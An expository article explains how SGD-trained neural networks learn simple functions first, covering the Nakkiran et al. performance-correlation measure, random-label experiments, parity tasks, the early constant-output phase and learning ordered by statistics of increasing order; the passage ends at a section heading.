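# How neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent learn simple functions first and complex ones later

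## What it means for a network to grow more complex during training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and networks trained this way tend to fit simple patterns in the examples early and complicated ones later. Researchers call this simplicity bias. They also use the term for a separate tendency of finished networks to be simple functions, which can be absent even when networks learn simple patterns first.

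Researchers are interested in this ordering mainly because it may partly explain why large networks usually do well on new examples, even though they have enough weights to memorise their training examples.

### How training works

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained a network on a small problem to illustrate their hypothesis about how learning proceeds. The network has to predict the label of a point in a disc of radius 1 from its coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. A sine curve crosses the disc, and points on one side are labeled 1 and points on the other side 0. A random tenth of the labels are then flipped, so each side has some wrong labels, which are called label noise.

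A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. Its decision boundary is where the label changes. A linear classifier computes $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + b$ and returns 1 if the result is positive, so its boundary is a straight line determined by the three numbers $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$. On the disc, this line can cross the sine curve but can't follow it. A linear classifier for images works the same way, with one coefficient for each pixel value.

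A network can follow the boundary between classes by passing the input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The units between input and output are called hidden units. Each setting of the weights gives one function, and so one boundary.

Training needs a score for how wrong the current function is. This is the loss, for example the average squared difference between prediction and label. At each step SGD picks a small random batch of examples $B$, works out how the loss on that batch would change with each weight, and moves all the weights slightly downhill:

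$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L_B(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L_B$ is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase in the loss), and $\eta$, the learning rate, controls the step size. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. With 1,000 examples and batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps.

Training accuracy is the fraction of training examples that the network gets right. Test accuracy is the same fraction for new examples from the same source, and a network that does well on these generalises. A network that does well on the training examples but badly on new ones has overfitted.

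### The random-label puzzle

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the older theory of why learning works bases its guarantees on the limited capacity of the whole collection of functions a learner can choose from. Capacity is roughly how flexibly that collection can fit arbitrary labels. Straight lines have low capacity, so if one sorts a thousand points correctly, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the line will probably sort the next thousand well too. But if the collection contains a function for every possible labelling, a perfect fit is no evidence that the chosen function will sort new points well.

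Neural networks are very flexible. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so there was no longer any relationship between photographs and labels to learn. Several standard networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, with the same settings used for the original labels. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of networks trained without the usual methods for discouraging overfitting.

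| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

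Test accuracy on random labels matches the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten classes. The high training accuracy surprised people. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the correct ones. On ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, a network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

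Regularisers, the usual devices against overfitting, improve test accuracy on real labels, but not by enough to explain most of it. With two of them switched on, the Inception network's test accuracy rose from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can produce any labelling of $n$ points with $d$ coordinates each. For 1,000 points in the disc, that is 2,002 weights, which is very few by modern standards.

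As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the random-label result shows that an explanation of generalisation based on the architecture alone is too weak, and that it must also include the data or the training algorithm. The result doesn't show that deep networks cannot generalise, since they plainly do.

Some weights fit the training set but fail on new data, and SGD will find them if it starts in the wrong place. Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated this on a simpler relative of the disc problem, with points drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve, a straight true boundary and 10 per cent label noise. They prepared a good and a bad starting point, each with 88 per cent training accuracy. For the good one, they ran SGD for 100 steps from random weights. For the bad one, they fitted the network to the training set together with a batch of extra points that had random labels.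 Further training from the bad start fitted the whole training set but did not improve accuracy on new points. The starting point and the path therefore matter, and a training accuracy of 88 per cent is a poor guide to which path the network is on.

### What happens on the disc

Nakkiran and colleagues plotted the network's decision boundary at successive stages of training on the disc. Early on, the boundary is almost a straight line through the middle, which classifies most points correctly but misses those in the bends of the sine curve. Later, it begins to follow the curve. Late in training, it bends around the points with flipped labels, until the network has fitted the noise as well.

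The true sine curve gets only about 90 per cent of the training points right, because a tenth of the labels are wrong. Any network with 100 per cent training accuracy has therefore fitted the wrong labels too. On fresh points with the same rate of flipped labels, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 90 per cent. The final network must therefore have a gap of at least ten points between training and test accuracy, as a general argument in Sterkenburg and colleagues implies. How far the gap exceeds ten points remains open. In the plotted example, the network's boundary still follows the sine curve overall and departs from it only near the mislabelled points.

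### Learned first, kept, and simple at the end

Discussions of simplicity bias often run together three claims:

- The network learns simple things first.
- The network retains them, meaning that what it learned early still accounts for part of its success after it has fitted all the training data.
- The function at the end of training is simple.

If the data contain flipped labels and training continues until the network fits every one of them, the network has to become very complex. This is a weak point in a common summary of the field, which is roughly that SGD learns simple functions first, adds complexity only as far as the data require, and so avoids overfitting. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) describes the theories in about these terms.

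In the disc example, the network first learns a nearly straight boundary. The final boundary keeps the wave but also has a kink or an island for every noisy point, so it is complex by any count of bends. A network can therefore learn simple functions first and still end with a complex one. If the final function were always simple, there would be little difference in complexity between the functions learned early and late.

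Learning a simple function early doesn't guarantee that the network will retain it either. A network could in principle find the straight line, then overwrite it completely while memorising the points one by one, and end with perfect training accuracy and a useless boundary. Experiments show that this doesn't usually happen. Nakkiran and colleagues treat retention as a separate claim with its own evidence, and their explanation of generalisation depends on it. If the network forgot the simple classifier, having learned it would matter little for test accuracy.

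### Order of learning versus choice of solution

Infinitely many boundaries classify every training point in the disc correctly. One follows the sine curve and makes a tiny loop around each noisy point. Another makes large bulges around the noisy points, which mislabel the area nearby. Both have the same training accuracy, but the one with tiny loops will do much better on new points. If training tends to end at one kind of boundary rather than the other, it has a bias in the choice of solution. A bias in the order of learning concerns the sequence of boundaries that training passes through along the way.

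The order in which a network learns might determine which solution it reaches. If it has already found the wave when it starts to fit the noise, and then makes only local changes to its fit, it will end with tight loops. This is roughly Nakkiran and colleagues' thesis. But SGD can also favor one solution regardless of the order in which it learns, as in linear regression with more weights than examples. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example, so SGD ends there. It is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

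The same argument shows that the solution depends on the starting weights. If they are not zero, SGD ends at the perfect fit nearest to them. Something similar can happen in real networks. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 by SGD with a low learning rate, varying only the scale of the random initial weights. Training accuracy was above 99.5 per cent in every case, but test accuracy ranged from 58.6 to 85.0 per cent. The difference vanished with a well-tuned training recipe. The claim that SGD prefers simple solutions is therefore incomplete without details of how SGD was run.

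### Five meanings of "complexity"

So far "simple" has meant "nearly straight", which works for a disc and for little else. The research uses at least five meanings.

- Agreement with a simple model: a network is simple to the extent that a linear classifier, or a small network, accounts for its correct predictions.
- Order of input statistics: a network is simple if it relies only on the averages of each class and on how pairs of input values vary together, and more complex if it also uses relations among three or more.
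- Frequency: a function is simple if its output changes slowly as the input moves.
- Number of hidden units: a function is simple if a network with few hidden units could compute it.
- Description length: a function is simple if a short formula or program specifies it.

A function can be simple by one measure of complexity and very complex by another. For example, the curve $\sin(\alpha x)$ with an enormous $\alpha$ has a short formula but oscillates rapidly, so it is simple by description length and complex by frequency. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite this family of curves to show that parameter count is not a reliable guide to flexibility, since the family has infinite capacity with only one adjustable parameter. They add that description length depends on the language used, so a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another.

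Agreement with a simple model measures only how the network behaves on the inputs it actually receives. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network on points lying almost along a single line, with labels from a linear classifier plus noise. After a few hundred steps, the network agreed closely with a linear classifier on the data, but its boundary was very crooked away from the data. The near-straight early boundary on the disc therefore slightly overstates how linear a network is early in training. "The network starts out linear" usually means that some linear classifier gives nearly the same answers on realistic inputs.

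### Where the idea came from

In the early 1990s, physicists and computer scientists studied networks small or regular enough to solve by hand. Some had no nonlinear step, so their output was a linear function of their inputs. Refinetti and colleagues credit Le Cun and others with finding in 1991 that such networks, starting from small weights, learn the most relevant directions of the target first. Saxe and others later worked out the training dynamics of deep linear networks. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts that these networks learn the strongest correlations between input and output first and the noisy ones late.

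In 1995 Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analysed learning in a nonlinear network. A "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network of the same kind, using a new example at every step. When the inputs have very many coordinates, a small set of exact equations describes the whole course of learning. With three hidden units in each network, the student's units all start to do nearly the same job, each pointing along the sum of the teacher's three directions. Together they act like a single unit, and the error plateaus. Tiny differences left over from the random start then grow until each student unit matches a different teacher unit, and the error falls to zero. The student has gone from effectively one hidden unit to three, without memorising, since no example is repeated.

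Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks learn real data the same way they learn noise. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got some examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. So real data contain easy examples, which networks learn early regardless of their starting weights. Random labels, by contrast, are slow to fit, in part because the weight updates from different examples tend to cancel, as *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains.

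Arpit and colleagues also tried to measure complexity directly, using the fraction of data points for which a small change to the input would flip the network's answer. A high fraction means that many data points lie close to a decision boundary. The fraction was much higher for networks trained on noise than for those trained on real images. By 2019 other groups had reported that networks fit low frequencies first and that deep networks begin by learning the examples that shallow ones can also classify. Nakkiran and colleagues then asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. They conjectured that networks continue to learn simpler functions before more complex ones well beyond the linear stage, but conceded that the correct measure of complexity was unclear and might depend on the data, the architecture and the initial weights.

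## The first phase: a network that acts like a linear classifier

Accuracy alone can't show whether a network early in training has learned roughly what a linear classifier has. Suppose both get 75 per cent of test images right. If they have learned roughly the same thing, they will mostly be right about the same images. Otherwise, their correct answers may overlap only as much as those of any two classifiers this accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues (listed by NeurIPS with Kalimeris as first author) devised a measure to distinguish these cases, and used it to argue that a linear classifier accounts for almost all of a network's early progress.

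### Measuring how much success two classifiers share

The measure rests on entropy, which is uncertainty counted in bits. If a label is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, its entropy is

$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

An even split gives 1 bit and a certain label gives 0. Let $Y$ be the true label of a random example, $F$ the network's prediction and $L$ the linear classifier's. $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, and $H(Y\mid F)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows $F$. Mutual information is the difference:

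$$I(F;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid F)$$

For balanced labels this runs from 0 bits for coin-flipping to 1 bit for perfect prediction, and it rises with accuracy in between, so it can serve as a score. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows $L$:

$$I(F;Y\mid L) = H(Y\mid L) - H(Y\mid F,L)$$

This is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier can't explain. Nakkiran and colleagues subtract it from the whole and call the result the performance correlation:

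$$\mu(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L)$$

Swapping $F$ and $L$ doesn't change $\mu$, and $\mu$ can't exceed the information that either classifier carries about the label. Dividing $\mu$ by $I(F;Y)$ gives the share of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for. If the ratio is 1, the network's prediction adds no information about the label beyond what the linear classifier's prediction provides.

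Suppose the labels are balanced and two classifiers, $F$ and $L$, are each 80 per cent accurate on both labels. Knowing $L$'s prediction leaves $h(0.2) = 0.722$ bits of uncertainty about the label, so each classifier provides $1 - 0.722 = 0.278$ bits of information about it. If the two always agree, $F$ provides no information beyond $L$, and $\mu$ is 0.278 bits.

Now suppose that their errors are independent given the label. Both are right with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they disagree the remaining 0.32 of the time. When they agree, they are right in $0.64/0.68 = 94.1$ per cent of cases, which leaves $h(0.059) = 0.323$ bits. When they disagree, their votes cancel and leave a full bit. So

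$$H(Y\mid F,L) = 0.68 \times 0.323 + 0.32 \times 1 = 0.540$$

The network therefore adds $0.722 - 0.540 = 0.182$ bits to the linear classifier, and $\mu = 0.278 - 0.182 = 0.096$. The ratio is 0.34, which is above zero because two good classifiers agree more often than chance even when their errors are independent.

A conference reviewer of Nakkiran and colleagues' paper asked whether $\mu$ would look the same if the network first learned exactly the examples that the linear classifier gets wrong. It would not, because $\mu$ is slightly negative when both classifiers are 80 per cent accurate and never wrong on the same example, as the last row of the table shows.

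| Errors of the two classifiers | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Bits the network adds | $\mu$ in bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.278 | 1 |
| Independent given the label | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.182 | 0.096 | 0.34 |
| Never together | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.322 | −0.044 | −0.16 |

The same reviewer asked why the plain mutual information between the two predictions, $I(F;L)$, wouldn't suffice. Mutual information counts all agreement, including agreement that doesn't help predict the label. If two classifiers both output whether a photograph is bright, in a task where brightness is unrelated to the label, their mutual information would be high but $\mu$ would be zero. After reading the reply, the reviewer accepted the measure but not the claim that the findings were new.

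### Four tasks with two labels

Nakkiran and colleagues chose tasks with two labels, because a linear classifier is then the obvious simplest model. One task uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and asks whether a digit is 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. Two use CIFAR-10: animals against objects, and the first five classes in the standard order against the last five. The second split is fairly arbitrary, since it puts cats with aeroplanes and dogs with trucks. The last task is artificial. The inputs are random points with 100 coordinates, and the label is

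$$y = \text{sign}\big(\langle w, x\rangle + \sin\langle w', x\rangle\big)$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are perpendicular directions. Like the disc problem, it has a flat boundary with a wave added.

The team used ordinary networks, one with four convolutional layers for the images and a small fully connected one for the artificial task. They trained them using plain SGD with no regularisation and steps small enough to stretch out the early phase, and repeated every experiment ten times from new random weights. To estimate the information quantities, they counted how often each of the eight combinations of the network's answer, the linear classifier's answer and the true label occurred on the test set.

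They define the first phase as lasting until step $T_0$, when the network's information about the label first equals the linear classifier's. In all four tasks, $\mu$ stays close to $I(F;Y)$ during this phase, whereas it would fall behind from the start if the network learned linear and non-linear patterns side by side. In *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, a set of notes on a seminar lecture, Theodosis (2021) describes the two curves as separating only near the point where the linear classifier has reached its best possible accuracy.

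Some overlap is inevitable, as the 0.34 in the worked example shows, so the ratio needs a baseline. The team used a null model, a classifier that gives the true label on a random fraction of examples and guesses on the rest. They set the fraction so that the null model carries as much information as the linear classifier. The table gives the ratios at $T_0$.

| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Ratio, linear classifier | Ratio, null model |
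|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0–4 against 5–9 | about 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | about 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five against last five | about 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 100-dimensional sinusoid | about 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text conflicts with them, giving the ratios 0.80 and 0.31 for the first-five-against-last-five task. The appendix is probably right, because two classifiers that are 58 per cent accurate and err independently have a ratio of about 0.03, far below 0.31. The same calculation at 87 per cent gives 0.52, which matches the null figure for MNIST.

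If two classifiers are each 75 per cent accurate, with errors spread evenly over the two labels, a ratio of 0.80 means that they disagree on about 15 per cent of images. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 37.5 per cent. So the network at $T_0$ resembles the linear classifier far more than its accuracy alone requires. But "almost all" somewhat overstates the resemblance at the end of the phase, when the linear classifier doesn't supply between a fifth and a quarter of the network's information. The MNIST result is also weaker than it looks, because two classifiers that are each 87 per cent accurate must agree on most digits.

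Many different linear classifiers do about equally well on the first-five-against-last-five task, and the one the network resembles may depend on its initial weights. The team therefore trained the linear classifier to imitate the network's answers at $T_0$. The result shows that some linear classifier mimics the network, which isn't trivial, since an arbitrary function of the pixels would have no good linear imitator. It doesn't show that anyone could have identified that classifier in advance. The comparison with the null model also makes the result on this task look better, because the null model wasn't fitted to the network.

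Nor does a high ratio in any of these tasks mean that the network's boundary is straight, as the single-line experiment showed.

### Easy examples as a rival explanation

A more general weakness of the null model is that it spreads its errors at random over the images, while real classifiers tend to misclassify the same blurred or oddly posed ones. If a network and a linear classifier are both more accurate on the same images, $\mu$ will be higher than the null model predicts, even if the network computes something quite unlike a linear function.

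*Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) found that networks learn the examples in standard benchmarks in a similar order, in both the training and test sets. The order is most similar among networks with the same architecture. Networks with different architectures also start with the same examples, though the more powerful one may go on to learn more. The pattern held for many image benchmarks and one text benchmark, but it disappeared on some artificial data. Learning methods other than neural networks sometimes followed a different order on the same data, so the shared order depends on the learner as well as the data.

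Mangalam and Prabhu (2019), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?*, compared deep networks with two kinds of shallow model, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They used the full versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They trained each shallow model and split the test set into the examples it got right and those it got wrong. After every training step of the deep network, they divided its accuracy on the first group by its accuracy on the second.

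The ratio starts at 1, since a random network does equally badly on both parts. It then climbs to a sharp peak, sometimes within a fifth of the first epoch, and slowly declines. If the split were irrelevant to how the deep network learns, the ratio would have stayed near 1. Mangalam and Prabhu argue that if the network learned both parts concurrently, with one merely easier, the ratio would have risen steadily without a peak. The decline is less informative than the rise, because the ratio has to fall as the network gets nearly everything right. It never returns to 1, though, because even after hundreds of epochs the network does better on the examples that the shallow model can classify correctly.

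This extends the finding to tasks with many classes, but neither shallow model is linear, so the result supports the broader claim that networks first learn what some simpler model can also learn. Mangalam and Prabhu also found a few examples in these datasets that the shallow model classified correctly and the deep network did not. On MNIST, no such examples remained once training had converged. Whether a shallow model can learn an example is thus a decent but imperfect guide to how easily a deep network will learn it.

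Nakkiran and colleagues had only preliminary results for more than two classes, but they said these suggested the same pattern. Some later work treats the linear first phase as established. For example, *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks learn from noisy data, cites it as background without retesting it.

### Comparing outputs directly

Comparing the network's numerical outputs with those of one linear model, chosen in advance, is a better way to tell whether the network has learned a linear function or just gets the same easy examples right as a linear model. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, and proved that the outputs must match for a simple kind of network.

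Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ units and takes inputs with $d$ coordinates:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} v_r\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w_r, x\rangle}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the nonlinear activation function, $w_r$ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit $r$, and $v_r$ is its outgoing weight. The hidden units start in pairs whose outputs cancel, so the network initially outputs zero for every input. They also train a linear model, starting from zero, with the same learning rate and data.

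The simplest version of the theorem concerns training only the weights $w_r$. It requires the number of examples and the number of hidden units each to exceed roughly $d^{1+\alpha}$, for some fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and ¼. Then, with high probability, for every step up to

$$T = c\cdot\frac{d\log d}{\eta}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\eta$ the learning rate, the average squared gap between the two models' outputs on the training set is at most of order $d^{-\Omega(\alpha)}$. That is some negative power of $d$, so the gap shrinks as the inputs gain coordinates. A similar bound holds on new examples from the same source. If the inputs vary appreciably in every direction, $T$ is also long enough for the linear model to come close to its best fit. This is the pattern that Nakkiran and colleagues measured: the network follows the linear model until the linear model has little left to learn.

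The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input $x'$ changes the network's output at another input $x$. In a linear model, this influence is proportional to their inner product $\langle x, x'\rangle$, plus perhaps a constant. In a network, it is a curved function of the inner product and the inputs' lengths. But when the number of coordinates $d$ is large, random inputs have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other, so $\langle x, x'\rangle/d$ is close to zero for almost every pair. Over such a small range, a smooth curve is nearly straight, so the network's kernel is close to a linear model's.

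Even if the kernels are close for each pair of examples, many small discrepancies could add up to a strong non-linear pattern. Hu and colleagues rule this out by showing that, with $n$ examples, the discrepancy is at most of order $n/d^{1+\alpha}$ in any direction, while the linear kernel has strength of order $n/d$ in its strongest direction. The network therefore has little time to learn anything non-linear before $T$.

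The result assumes nothing about the labels except that they are bounded. It concerns gradient descent on the whole training set, so a linear first phase doesn't require SGD's random batches in this setting. Many earlier results of this type required an extremely wide network whose kernel stays fixed throughout training, but this one doesn't.

The result depends on strong assumptions about the inputs. They must have mean zero and be linear transformations of vectors with independent random coordinates, and photographs don't meet the second condition. If the outgoing weights $v_r$ are trained too, the matching model generally needs an extra feature that depends on the input's length, so it is no longer strictly linear. In a test where the label depended on the input's length, the model with this feature tracked the network much better than the one without it. The match may also fail in regions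 where data are rare.

Hu and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with 50 coordinates and 20,000 training examples. The network and the linear model had indistinguishable losses for the first 1,000 steps, and their outputs on individual test examples also agreed well. The network kept improving after the linear model had stopped.

They next tried cats against horses from CIFAR-10, with the images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and 10,000 training examples. A fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four hidden layers, both matched the linear model for about 1,000 steps before they began to reduce the part of their test error that no linear function of the pixels could remove. The theorem does not cover this result. The match is better evidence for linearity than $\mu$ alone, because two models that only did well on the same images would not be expected to produce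 the same numbers.

### Labels with no linear part

Acting like a linear model helps only if a linear function can at least partly predict the label. Theodosis describes a task, called parity, where no linear function can. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of the values at certain hidden positions. Flipping the value at any hidden position flips the label, whatever the other values are. So if there are at least two hidden positions, knowing a single value doesn't help predict the label, and the output of any linear function has zero correlation with the label.

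Hu and colleagues' theorem still applies to inputs like these. The network follows the linear model, which has almost nothing to find.

If the hidden set can be any subset of the positions, SGD also makes little progress later in training. There are $2^d$ possible parities, and no two of them are correlated with each other. The total squared correlation of any fixed function, including one that describes how the network's output responds to a weight, is split among all of them, so the true parity's share is $1/2^d$ on average. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about which positions matter, and SGD needs a number of steps exponential in $d$, whatever the architecture. The difficulty lies in the training method, since a small network can compute a parity, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the hidden positions from about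 $2d$ examples.

Parities over a few positions are easier to learn. According to *Sometimes less is more*, standard networks can learn a parity over $k$ of $n$ positions in about $n^{O(k)}$ steps. The transition is abrupt, but it follows gradual progress that doesn't show in the loss curve. So networks can learn some data without a useful linear phase, which is one reason it matters that Nakkiran and colleagues limit their claims to "natural settings".

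### The best constant guess

Another phase may come before the linear one. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, report that networks first learn to give the same answer to every input. The best such answer, called the optimal constant solution, is the single output that minimises the average loss. With squared error, it is the average of the labels. If 70 per cent of the training images show dogs, and the label is 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else, a network at this stage outputs about 0.7 for every image.

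Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments couldn't have detected this stage. A constant prediction gives no information about the true label, no matter how common the predicted label is, so it adds nothing to $I(F;Y)$ or $\mu$.

Rubruck and colleagues used a task with eight inputs, each with three correct labels. The labels form a hierarchy, so those at the top apply to many inputs and those at the bottom to few. They tracked how well a learner rejects labels that don't apply. A learner that has found only the average will assign the common labels too freely, so its rejections should become worse for labels at the top of the hierarchy. Convolutional networks with classes of digits as inputs showed this pattern, and so did linear networks, but only if they had bias terms.

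A bias term is a learnable constant added to a unit's weighted sum. It behaves like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Because every example shares that input, all the examples together move the weight towards the average label. Patterns that distinguish one example from another receive less combined influence from the data. For linear networks, Rubruck and colleagues proved that under suitable symmetry in the data, the constant answer (the same output for every input) is the strongest pattern relating inputs to outputs, and the network learns it fastest, even if the bias starts at zero.

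However, a convolutional network without bias terms still moved towards the constant answer on ordinary digit images, probably because the images resemble each other. Most are dark at the edges and bright in the middle, so they share something close to a constant input. To test this, the researchers placed each class of digit in a separate part of a larger image, which removed the correlations between classes. The network then no longer moved towards the constant answer early in training.

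They also gave the task to people, with planets as the inputs and plants as the labels. Ten participants trained for about an hour a day over three days and received full feedback on every trial. Early on, they too chose the widely shared plants for planets where those plants didn't belong. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. Linear networks without bias terms learn the task without showing this pattern, so the task doesn't force it on every learner. The comparison between people and networks is only qualitative, and we can't tell from it whether people's early errors come from something like a bias term or from similarities among the pictures.

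Larger models have a similar early phase. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study training and not just finished models, cites evidence that very early in training, language models' predictions track how often each word occurs overall. These frequencies are close to the best guess a model can make if it ignores the preceding text.

### After the linear phase

Once the network's score passes the linear classifier's, any further improvement must come from something non-linear. Nakkiran and colleagues found evidence that the network retains the linear part after this point. In all four tasks, $\mu$ levels off near $I(L;Y)$, the linear classifier's own information about the label, and doesn't shrink noticeably, even when training continues until the network fits every training example. Equivalently, $I(L;Y\mid F)$ stays near zero, so someone who knows the network's answer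 would learn almost nothing more about the label from the linear classifier.

Part of the plateau follows from high accuracy alone. If a network predicted every test label correctly, $\mu$ would equal $I(L;Y)$ exactly, regardless of what the network had kept or discarded during training, because no other classifier could add information about the labels. On an easy task like MNIST, a plateau is therefore weak evidence of retention.

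It is more informative where the final network still makes mistakes. If a linear classifier is 75 per cent accurate, the final network is 90 per cent accurate, and their errors are unrelated, $\mu$ would be only about 63 per cent of $I(L;Y)$. A network that had overwritten its linear knowledge while improving in other ways could therefore show a clear drop in $\mu$, but Nakkiran and colleagues saw none. They show the plateau in plots without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how close to complete the retention is. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that fitting noisy examples need not destroy a good starting solution.

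To see whether learning continues in stages, they trained an 18-layer residual network on the first-five-against-last-five task, where it exceeded 90 per cent accuracy. A residual network adds each block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. They replaced the linear classifier with convolutional networks of 2, 4 and 6 layers. The ratios below are for the training step at which the large network's information about the label matched that of each smaller network.

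| Comparison network | Ratio | Ratio, null model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 4 layers | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 6 layers | 0.72 | 0.40 |

At first, each of the smaller networks accounts for most of what the large one has learned. The curve for the 2-layer network then levels off, followed in turn by the curves for the deeper ones, and none of the curves falls later. This result extends the claim from "linear first" to "simpler first", with the number of layers as the measure of complexity.

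This result is weaker than the linear one. The stages are less clearly separated for the 4- and 6-layer networks than for the 2-layer one, and the margin over the null model falls from 0.48 to 0.32 as the comparison network gets deeper. More accurate classifiers necessarily overlap more, which leaves less room for a difference. This experiment also used an optimiser with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, and trained the smaller networks on the finished large network's answers for the training images instead of the original labels. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this procedure may not find the small network that best explains the large one at each stage.

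They also concede that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity. The measure has some independent support. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) defines an example's prediction depth as the number of hidden layers after which a trained network's final answer is effectively settled. Examples that look harder to people have greater prediction depth, and the results are consistent across architectures and random starts. Examples with lower prediction depth also tend to be learned earlier in training. But prediction depth is measured within a single trained network, and a separate four-layer network may not be able to learn an answer that settles by the fourth layer of a larger one. Counting layers also doesn't show which features of the images a network uses at each stage.

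## From class averages to higher-order statistics of the data

A network can behave like a linear classifier early in training, but this similarity doesn't show which properties of the images either one uses. Refinetti and colleagues propose that a network first uses the average image of each class, then the way pairs of pixels vary together, and only later relations among three or more pixels. They call this the distributional simplicity bias. Complexity here means the order of a statistic, which is the number of input values it relates to one another.

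### Means, covariances and cumulants

A simple example is a set of tiny images, in two classes, whose pixels are each bright (+1) or dark (−1). If the first pixel is usually bright in one class and usually dark in the other, the classes have different means, and you can guess the label fairly well from that pixel alone. The covariance of two pixels is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the pixels tend to be bright together and negative if one tends to be bright when the other is dark. Two classes can have equal means but different covariances, or have equal means and covariances and differ only in how three pixels are related.

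| Lowest-order difference | Images in class 1 | Images in class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | + | − |
| Covariance | + +, − − | + −, − + |
| Third-order statistic | + + +, + − −, − + −, − − + | − − −, − + +, + − +, + + − |

In both classes of the last row, every pixel is bright half the time and every pair of pixels agrees half the time. Only the product of all three pixel values differs between the classes, so this is a small parity task.

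The average product of $k$ pixel values is a moment of order $k$. Moments of high order partly repeat what the lower ones contain. For example, three unrelated pixels that each have mean 0.5 have a third-order moment of 0.125, although there is no relation between them. A cumulant subtracts the part that lower orders already account for. The second-order cumulant is the covariance. For a single variable with mean zero, the fourth-order cumulant is

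$$\mathbb{E}[x^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]^2$$

The fourth cumulant is zero for a Gaussian, the bell curve, because a Gaussian's mean and covariance determine everything else about it. For values spread evenly over an interval of length $L$, the fourth cumulant is $-L^4/120$.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Each class therefore has 3,072 means, about 4.7 million variances and covariances, and about 4.8 billion third-order cumulants. Nobody can test these statistics one at a time to see which ones a network uses, so researchers have either solved very small models or changed whole groups of statistics at once.

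### What a single neuron learns

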